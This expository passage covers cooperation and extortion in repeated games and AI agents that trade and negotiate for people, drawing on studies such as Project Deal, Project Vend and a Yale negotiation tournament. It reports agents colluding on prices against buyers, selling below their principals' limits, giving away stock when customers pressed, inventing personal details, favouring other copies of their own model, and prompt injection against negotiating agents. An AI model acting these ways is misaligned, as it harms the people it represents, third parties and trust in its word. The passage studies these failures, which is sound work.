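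In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used no special update rule. Their agents could adapt to a partner during a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen simple strategies, without being told which it was facing. These agents learned to cooperate, but agents that played only other learners, or knew whom they were playing, learned to defect.

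Further experiments suggest why. An agent that adapts to its partner is open to extortion, because the partner can cooperate just enough to draw out more cooperation than it gives. Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two such extortioners against each other, each one's attempts at extortion drew more cooperation out of the other, and both ended up cooperating.

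A method published in November 2026 can produce both results. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to discover a learning rule, called DUOS, by rewarding the network for what the agent earned over a whole series of matches. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen.

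In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. A naive learner fared much worse against DUOS, cooperating 92.9% of the time after 50 matches while DUOS cooperated only 16.4% of the time. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore drawn out the naive learner's cooperation by changing its own behaviour over the matches, not through its final policy alone.

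DUOS had the best average score across five games among the methods that played them all, though none of its partners were people. In Chicken, it mostly crashed into two rivals that refused to swerve, and in a more complex game it learned nothing more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

Shaping can also benefit both parties if the shaper's incentives favour it. In one experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers changed a language-model agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. The agent then led a naive partner to mutual cooperation in every run, whereas pairs without a shaper always ended in mutual defection. DUOS, by contrast, maximised only its own return and exploited the partner that allowed it.

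### Machines that signal their intentions

People won't play thousands of practice rounds with an agent, so it has to establish cooperation quickly. S++, the best algorithm in Crandall and colleagues' comparison, did this with copies of itself but not with people. Across four repeated games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People playing each other did not cooperate consistently either.

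Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm the ability to talk. The new version, S#, works as follows:

1. From the description of the game, it computes a set of strategies. Some propose a pattern of play and punish departures from it, some follow the partner's lead, and one learns from experience.
2. It keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it considers achievable, and sets aside strategies that could not reach it.
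3. Among the rest, it favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal.
4. It follows one strategy for several rounds, sending messages from a fixed list that describe what the strategy is doing.
5. It adjusts its aspiration level according to what it earned, and repeats the process.

The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and players don't have to do what they say. In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game with each other and with S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. S# sent more threats and less praise than people did, but participants found its messages just as useful.

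Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Once S# had established cooperation, it rarely stopped cooperating, and it usually did what it said it would. Many people broke off successful cooperation and almost always lost points as a result, and a sizeable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# agents if they had been as loyal and honest as the S# agents.

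The participants did not know whether their partner was a machine, which may have helped S#. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that people tend to cooperate less with agents they know are not human, and to exploit them more.

### When extortion pays

That bias might seem to make considerate behaviour even more important for a machine. One experiment found the opposite.

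In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. The player only has to cooperate with the right probability after each possible result of the previous round. Here are an extortionate and a generous strategy of this kind:

| Result of the last round | Extortionate: chance of cooperating | Generous: chance of cooperating |
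|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0% | 18.2% |
| Only the human cooperated | 53.8% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

With the extortionate strategy, the agent's gain over the 1 point per round from mutual defection is always three times the human's. With the generous strategy, if the players average less than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, the agent falls short by three times as much as the human. The human earns most against either strategy by always cooperating. Against the extortionate strategy, this gives the human 1.91 points per round and the agent 3.73.

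Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested strong and mild versions of the generous and extortionate strategies on 60 people for 60 rounds, without telling them that they were playing a program. The generous strategies earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated with the generous strategies 67.7% of the time, but with the extortionate ones only 34.2% of the time. Against the stronger extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often gave up about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. People were paying to punish unfairness, which fits Azaria's argument that a selfish agent loses by provoking its partners.

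In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strategies in the table. They varied the number of rounds and whether participants knew they were playing a program.

| Participants knew it was a program | Rounds | Which strategy earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26 per round) |
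| Yes | 60 | No significant difference |
| No | 500 | Generous |
| No | 60 | Generous |

In the first condition, people cooperated about as often with the extortioner (68%) as with the generous program (65%). Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The fixed relation between the scores implies that the extortioner's partners averaged about 1.65 over the whole game, while the generous program's partners averaged about 2.75.

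Wang and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to the claim that agents do better by being considerate. That claim assumes that people will punish a selfish agent even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the experiment, people who knew that their partner was a machine, and had time to learn what served them best, mostly gave in. Many commercial agents would meet both conditions, because they are open about being machines and deal with the same customers for years.

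Still, over the whole game the extortioner averaged slightly less than the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns, so an agent that quickly established cooperation and kept it going would have done at least as well. The generous program lost because people often defected against it and it forgave them. Wang and colleagues did not test a firmer strategy, such as tit-for-tat, or a program that sends messages.

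The participants also had no way to leave. Wang and colleagues note that people can't escape this kind of extortion without an outside option, so a customer who can switch to another company is in a stronger position. But power over who stays in a partnership can also be used to extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one person in each group could have a partner replaced. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who had the power but didn't extort earned 22.1.

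D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people who tried to extort others succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt destroyed cooperation.

### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Language-model agents often cooperate in repeated games, but it isn't always clear that they do so for strategic reasons. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which gives each a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but the net gain rises to 0.9.

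Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round played the Nash equilibrium. Another prompt, designed for cooperation over ten rounds, explained that everyone gains if all bids fall together and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, they lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a reciprocal strategy, but provides less evidence about whether it would find one unaided. Agents given a long-term goal without this advice changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on how they started.

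Yao and colleagues also studied a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and the total determines the price. They used the agents' written reasoning and moves in both games to fit a formula for how much weight an agent gives to the others' payoffs. This weight shrinks as the last round approaches and drops almost to zero when another agent defects. In effect, the agents adjust β, the weight on their own payoffs, according to how others behave, which a fixed weighted objective can't do. When the agents could see only the total of the bids, they couldn't tell who had defected and did not reach the cooperative result.

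*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found much less flexibility in a different game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120 units, a disaster wipes out everything the players have left with probability p. Players who split the cost equally keep 20 units each, while players in a group that pays nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average, so paying is better for the group only if p is above one half.

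Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero, which wasted the money. Several models correctly identified which choice was worth more at a given risk, yet their payments hardly changed.

The prompt's wording explains only part of this. The prompt called the fund a "climate account" and hinted at an equal split, but more neutral wording made little difference. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models paid less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

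The models also adapted poorly to their partners. When the other five players were programs that never paid, the group could not reach its target, yet no model settled on paying nothing. Since the members of a group all face the same disaster, whoever pays less earns more, and a fixed habit of paying is easy to exploit. It also makes the group fragile. If every other member paid exactly its share, the group often missed its target when one partner stopped paying in the last round.

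A group of copies of one such model looks like a group of skilled cooperators, so Huynh and colleagues argue that success among copies is not evidence of adaptability. Other tests have found too little cooperation. In *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, recent models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against drawing conclusions about real deployments from games like these, because the models' behaviour depends heavily on framing and the classic games probably appear in their training data. It suggests testing separate properties instead, including how easily others can exploit an agent.

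### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma cover only the two players and leave out anyone else their choices affect. If both suspects are guilty and keep silent, they do well, but the crime goes unsolved.

The same thing happens when the players are sellers. Suppose two companies can produce a good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

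| | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Sellers cooperate | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Cooperation is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, and it is the better outcome for them under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. For the buyers it is collusion, and it lowers social welfare by 10 when their payoffs are included.

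Repetition sustains collusion the same way it sustains any other cooperation. A seller that breaks the arrangement can make 20.25 in one round and then 16 per round if its rival goes back to competing. By the same calculation as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the arrangement holds if the chance of another round is at least (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16), or about 0.53.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents collude readily. Three to eight agents set prices for the same product, which had the same wholesale cost for each, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

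Preventing the agents from talking is therefore not enough. Making them more considerate of one another would make matters worse, because two sellers that each maximise their combined profit will choose the higher price. An agent that gave buyers the same weight as sellers would push the price down to cost, but few companies would deploy an agent that earned them nothing. A more realistic safeguard is a rule from outside the game, such as a legal limit on how sellers' agents may respond to each other's prices.

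## Acting for one person in dealings with others

Each pricing agent in Anthropic's collusion experiment worked for a seller. Such an agent has no stake of its own in the outcome. Its job is to serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) in dealings with a counterpart (the other party). The counterpart may deal directly or through an agent of its own.

Companies already use agents to negotiate contracts with suppliers, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that these companies are still working out how much authority to give the agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe individual users as trading off decision quality against effort saved. Someone who hates haggling might reasonably use an agent that haggles slightly worse than they would.

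MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* distinguishes negotiating for someone from mediating between parties. A mediator can aim for the outcome a fairness rule selects, but an agent that represents one party has to decide how far to favour that party. The agent can fail by misunderstanding what the party wants or by conceding too much.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let copies of Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could intervene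 once trading began.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

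| Measure | With Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth 12–13% of the price to a buyer or seller. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the price effects may be overestimates, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

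People hardly seemed to notice. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the comparison could also have missed a real preference, and perhaps nobody much minded losing two or three dollars. But the participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, while a real customer would see only one, and if their agent sold a bike for $38, they couldn't know that another agent would have got $65.

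Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the gain fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

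### Knowing what the principal wants

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but it had no information about what he owned and no way to ask him.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of ignorance in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's.

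The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but guessing would get 50%. An agent that misjudges two pairs in five can bargain well and still get a book its principal wanted less. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

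Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. The most likely way to improve the matches themselves is to learn more about the principal, through a longer interview or by checking back before closing a deal.

### Which agents win, and how

Project Deal compared two models from one company. At Yale, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, in which five models from three companies negotiated 15,000 times. In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* described them as leading models, but all five date from 2025.

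Each negotiation concerned one item from a catalogue of real listings. The seller had a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. The seller posted an asking price, and the two agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could write anything to each other, but an offer counted only if the agent submitted it through a separate command, so offers were never ambiguous. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items.

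When a deal was possible, the researchers measured how the parties split the gain. If the seller of the old car in the earlier example accepts $8,000, the price is $2,000 above the seller's minimum of $6,000 and $1,000 below the buyer's maximum of $9,000, so the seller gets two-thirds of the $3,000 gain. The last two columns also include failed negotiations, in which neither party gains anything.

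| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Buyer, counting failures | Seller, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The most one-sided pairings show how much the choice of agent could matter. A buyer using o3 against a seller using DeepSeek-V3 got 61.8% of the gain, while a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash against a seller using o3 got 11.6%. At those rates, the first buyer would pay about $7,150 for the car and the second about $8,650.

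As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then cut the gap between its asking price and its minimum by 55% each round, the fastest rate of any seller. With a minimum of $100, it would ask for roughly $304, then $192, then $141. Its high opening price left room for large concessions, and o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles.

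By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer gave up 67% of its remaining room per round and ended negotiations soonest. Despite these large concessions, its deal rate of 86.4% was the lowest in the tournament. Perhaps it reached its limit so early that it had nothing left to offer when the seller asked for a little more. The same model did reasonably well as a seller, so its weakness was specific to buying.

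The five models differ in many ways besides how they bargain, so the tournament can't prove that high opening prices caused o3's success. An even larger tournament had somewhat different results. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents had better outcomes. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they more often failed to reach one. The two results may be compatible, because warmth describes an agent's manner and the Yale measures describe its prices. For example, an agent can politely ask for three times its minimum and then lower its price quickly.

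The evidence on what makes a model a good negotiator is also mixed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, finds that more capable models gain more and are less likely to accept contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds no consistent link between a model's size and its performance, and that every model did worse when buying from a monopolist, since even a capable agent has little leverage without another seller to turn to.

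### Breaking the principal's limits

In a third of the Yale negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. The instructions prohibited agents from accepting a loss, and agents rarely accepted one except when selling to o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 for less than GPT-4.1's own minimum in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below its minimum in 9.5%. The other three models, including o3 itself, mostly avoided doing so.

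Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an example from another study in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent got a discount, but it committed the buyer to paying $900, which was $400 more than the buyer had hoped to spend. In that study's retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable.

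Ordinary software could prevent this kind of failure. If accepting an offer requires a separate command, as in the Yale experiment, a simple program can compare the price with the principal's limit and block the command if the price breaks that limit. Persuading the model to ignore the limit would then not be enough to close the deal. The check would not prevent a poor deal within the limit.

Training can also push an agent towards closing deals it should refuse. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models to bargain, first by having them imitate a stronger model's negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but lost some of the gain. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss.

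### An agent too eager to please

An agent can also serve its principal badly without breaking any stated limit. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

The shop lost money. When tungsten cubes became a craze among employees, the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a cube. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering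 them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. In an ordinary chat, Claude is usually supposed to help the person writing to it, but when it runs a shop, that person is the counterpart, and the principal is an owner who may say nothing for weeks.

This sort of generosity can reduce social welfare. Suppose the shop pays $80 for a cube and sells it for $40 to someone who values it at $50. The customer gains $10 and the shop loses $40, so together they are $30 worse off. Even an agent that gave the customer's utility the same weight as the shop's should have refused the sale.

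Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose, delivery estimates lengthened, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the changes that helped most.

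Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another Claude agent with the title of CEO. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the weaknesses of the agent it was supposed to check.

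Because Anthropic changed so much at once, the results can't show how much each change contributed. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Determined people could still exploit the shop. One employee nearly got the agents to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, which US law forbids, and others tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic let test the system, persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

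### What the agent owes the counterpart

A shopkeeping agent should clearly refuse to sell cubes at a loss, but it is less clear how hard an agent should bargain for the person it represents. Suppose an agent is buying the old car for someone who would pay up to $9,000, and the seller asks whether the buyer can go above $7,000.

On one view, the agent should do anything legal that helps its principal, which may include answering no. Human lawyers have some room to do this. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the official commentary, a party's bottom line doesn't usually count as such a fact. The case for pure advocacy is that a principal can rely on an agent that is loyal only to them, and the counterpart is free to hire one too. The agent also knows much less about what the counterpart wants than about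 what its principal wants, and Project Swap suggests that it may not know much about its principal either.

This argument depends on both sides having comparable agents, or at least being able to tell when they don't. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. The argument also depends on laws that adequately restrain advocates, and Anthropic observes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't yet exist. A single model may also represent millions of people, so one that routinely bluffs could change how much people trust anyone in the market, whereas one dishonest human negotiator affects a few deals.

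A more limited form of advocacy also requires the agent to be honest with the counterpart and show them basic consideration. The buyer's agent may open low, keep its principal's limit secret and walk away, but it must not falsely claim that the buyer can't pay more than $7,000. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude takes roughly this position, since its standards for professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

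Honesty hurts the principal's results less than one might expect. The most successful seller in the Yale tournament relied on high opening prices, and asking a high price is not lying. However, an honest agent needs a policy of never discussing its limit. If it refused to answer only when the truth would hurt its principal, the refusal would reveal the answer.

Basic consideration is harder to define. When GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its minimum, o3 couldn't see that minimum, so it couldn't be sure it was taking advantage of a mistake. A considerate agent can act only on signs it can see. If the seller's agent writes that it can't accept less than $6,000 and then accepts $5,500, the buyer's agent could at least ask it to confirm.

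Agents can also mislead people without intending to gain by it. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic attributes such inventions to the model playing the part of a human online. This one did no harm, but a seller's agent with the same habit might invent a service history for a car. A duty of honesty therefore requires checks on accuracy as well as good intentions.

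Third, the agent could maximise the two parties' joint welfare. As the car example showed, this gives no guidance on price. It would even allow a price of $9,500, which would leave the buyer worse off than no deal, so the agent would need separate rules to protect its principal and to choose the price. If both parties' agents maximised joint welfare, they would in effect be a single mediator, and there would be little reason to use two.

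Joint welfare is more useful when the parties have several things to settle. If the seller badly wants to keep the car until the end of the month and the buyer is in no hurry, a later handover makes the deal worth more to both. An advocate should look for such trades too, because a counterpart who gains on one term can concede on another. When the parties will deal with each other again, an advocate should also protect its principal's reputation. In these cases all three approaches will often lead to the same action. They differ most when strangers negotiate a single deal over price. Honest advocacy seems the most workable approach there, because the agent can bargain freely and the other side can believe what the agent says.

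### Trust between buying and selling agents

Agents that can believe each other find good trades more easily, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Statements such as "this is my final offer" are cheap talk unless something backs them up. The Yale experiment partly addresses this with a separate command for offers, which lets an agent trust that an offer is real even if it doubts the rest of the message.

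One party can also attack the other's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a message in the hope that the agent's model will obey it. Walsh reports that this was highly effective in the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues. Unlike a bluff, which is meant to change what the other side believes, an injection is meant to make the agent stop acting for its principal. A buyer's agent should therefore treat everything the seller's agent writes as information and never as an instruction.

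The opposite risk is that two agents are too friendly with each other. In the real market of Project Deal, a participant called Mikaela had told her agent to buy a gift for itself, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent, also Claude, replied that it loved the idea of the balls going to "a fellow Claude". Little money was at stake, but a seller would not want an agent that gives better terms to other AIs like itself.

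*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found a possible sign of the same thing in a larger sample. In four of five markets, GPT-4o reached deals more often with other GPT models than with models from other families. But similar models may just understand each other better, which would benefit both principals. To tell, a researcher would have to check whether the additional deals were good for the people the agents represented.

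### Why people might mislead their own agents

If an agent is honest or fair with the counterpart, its principal has a reason to lie to the agent. Suppose the car's buyer and seller both use agents that truthfully exchange their principals' limits and set the price halfway between those limits. If both people tell their agents the truth, the price is $7,500 and each gains $1,500.

Now the buyer claims a limit of $7,000. The agents settle on $6,500, so the buyer gains $2,500 and the seller $500. Neither agent has lied, but the buyer has used an honest agent to deliver a false message. The seller can do the same by claiming a minimum of $8,000. If both misreport, the seller's stated minimum is above the buyer's stated maximum, and the agents correctly conclude from these figures that no deal is possible. Each person then loses the $1,500 they would have gained if both had been honest.

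Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far people would exaggerate in this situation. Suppose each person's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, and neither knows the other's. In one equilibrium, the buyer reports two-thirds of their true limit plus $833, and the seller reports two-thirds of theirs plus $2,500. The car is still sold, because the buyer reports $6,833 and the seller reports $6,500. But they trade only if the buyer's true limit is at least $2,500 above the seller's, and on average about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

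A better pricing rule would not fully solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in the same year that when limits are private in this way, no voluntary trading system can achieve every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues mention this theorem as background to their finding that even the strongest agents miss some of the possible gains.

A principal has no such reason to lie to a pure advocate, because the advocate will do the exaggerating itself. An honest advocate that keeps the limit secret also removes much of the reason. The limit then mainly determines when the agent walks away, so a false one can make it reject a deal worth a lot to the principal. A buyer who claims a limit of $7,000 loses the car if the seller holds out for $7,200, even though buying at that price would have left the buyer $1,800 better off.

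Sellers in Project Deal who asked for aggressive bargaining also named higher asking prices and got more for their goods. They may have exaggerated to their agents or simply owned better things.

A user can gain by deceiving their own agent, even if it pursues only that user's interests. Kolumbus and Nisan show that users of no-regret learning agents generally have an incentive to misreport what they want. Suppose two people send such agents to drive for them on the narrow road, where the agents meet many times. One user tells their agent that giving way is worth −110 instead of 20. That agent learns always to go, the other learns to wait, and the first user gets 30 each time, because the false report works as a commitment. If both users misreport this way, their agents follow their instructions and crash at every meeting.

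## Testing the agent with people

An agent that always gives way on the narrow road gets 20 points whenever the human goes first. An agent that always goes also averages 20 if, in every 13 meetings, people wait for it in 12 and crash into it in one. A designer who recorded only the agents' scores would rate them equally, but the first agent's human partners average 30 points and the second's average about 11.

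A small test can miss rare crashes. If an agent crashes in 1 meeting out of 50, a test of 50 meetings has a 36% chance of including no crash. A test needs about 150 meetings to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### What to measure

A test should record the agent's utility, the person's utility, their sum, how evenly the two divide it, the effects on outsiders, and whether people would choose the agent again. The table gives invented scores for six versions of a traffic app. Points are averages per trip. The residents are people who live along the routes and put up with the traffic.

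| Version | Operator | Driver | Sum | Gap | Residents | Drivers who would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 | −2 | 30% |
| B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 7 | −1 | 70% |
| C | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 | −6 | 65% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −3 | 60% |
| E | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| F | 5 | 7 | 12 | 2 | −2 | 85% |

A is best for the operator and B for the driver. C has the largest sum, D the smallest gap, E the least effect on residents and F the most willing users. A designer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore make any of the six look best.

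Some of these measures are also misleading on their own. D divides the points equally, but F gives the driver more, gives the operator the same and disturbs residents less. The egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smaller of the two parties' scores, would select C. But counting residents lowers C's total from 14 to 8 and moves it from first place to fifth.

Even a full set of scores may not show how an agent got its results. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not to the others. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language-model agents and to groups of agents they had programmed for the game.

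In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the best language-model agents achieved 62%, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, and other people often refused. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The specially programmed agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they still achieved the most, up to 80% of the largest possible gain.

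GPT-4o is an old model, and no group mixed people with agents. Still, an agent that habitually gives away chips loses nothing if the rest of its group is equally generous, but it could lose a lot to a hard bargainer. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's strategy as well as its results, and whether that strategy suits the people it deals with or acts for.

They also looked for missed opportunities. In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered a trade worth $2.00, but the first player no longer had enough red chips to accept. GPT-4o often traded its chips away too early in this way, which they could not have seen from its total score.

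### Whether people would choose the agent again

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2024) is a good model for measuring people's preferences. The study used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a small room where coins of both colours appear at random. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player is tempted to take every coin, although both do better if they take only coins of their own colour.

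The researchers used self-play to train agents with two values of social value orientation, the angle that Schwarting and colleagues estimated for drivers. Agents at 0° maximised their own points, and agents at 45° gave the other player's points equal weight. Each type had a steady version and a clumsy version, which replaced half its actions with random ones.

In the first experiment, each person played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each of the four agents. After every round, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 for warmth (how "warm" and "well-intentioned" it seemed) and for competence (how "competent" and "intelligent"). After every second round, they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second experiment was the same, except that both players received 2 extra points for every coin that either collected, so nobody could lose points.

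These two experiments measured stated preferences, while the third measured revealed preferences, meaning what people choose when the choice has consequences. Each participant played one round with an agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Participants earned a bonus for their points, so a bad choice could cost them money.

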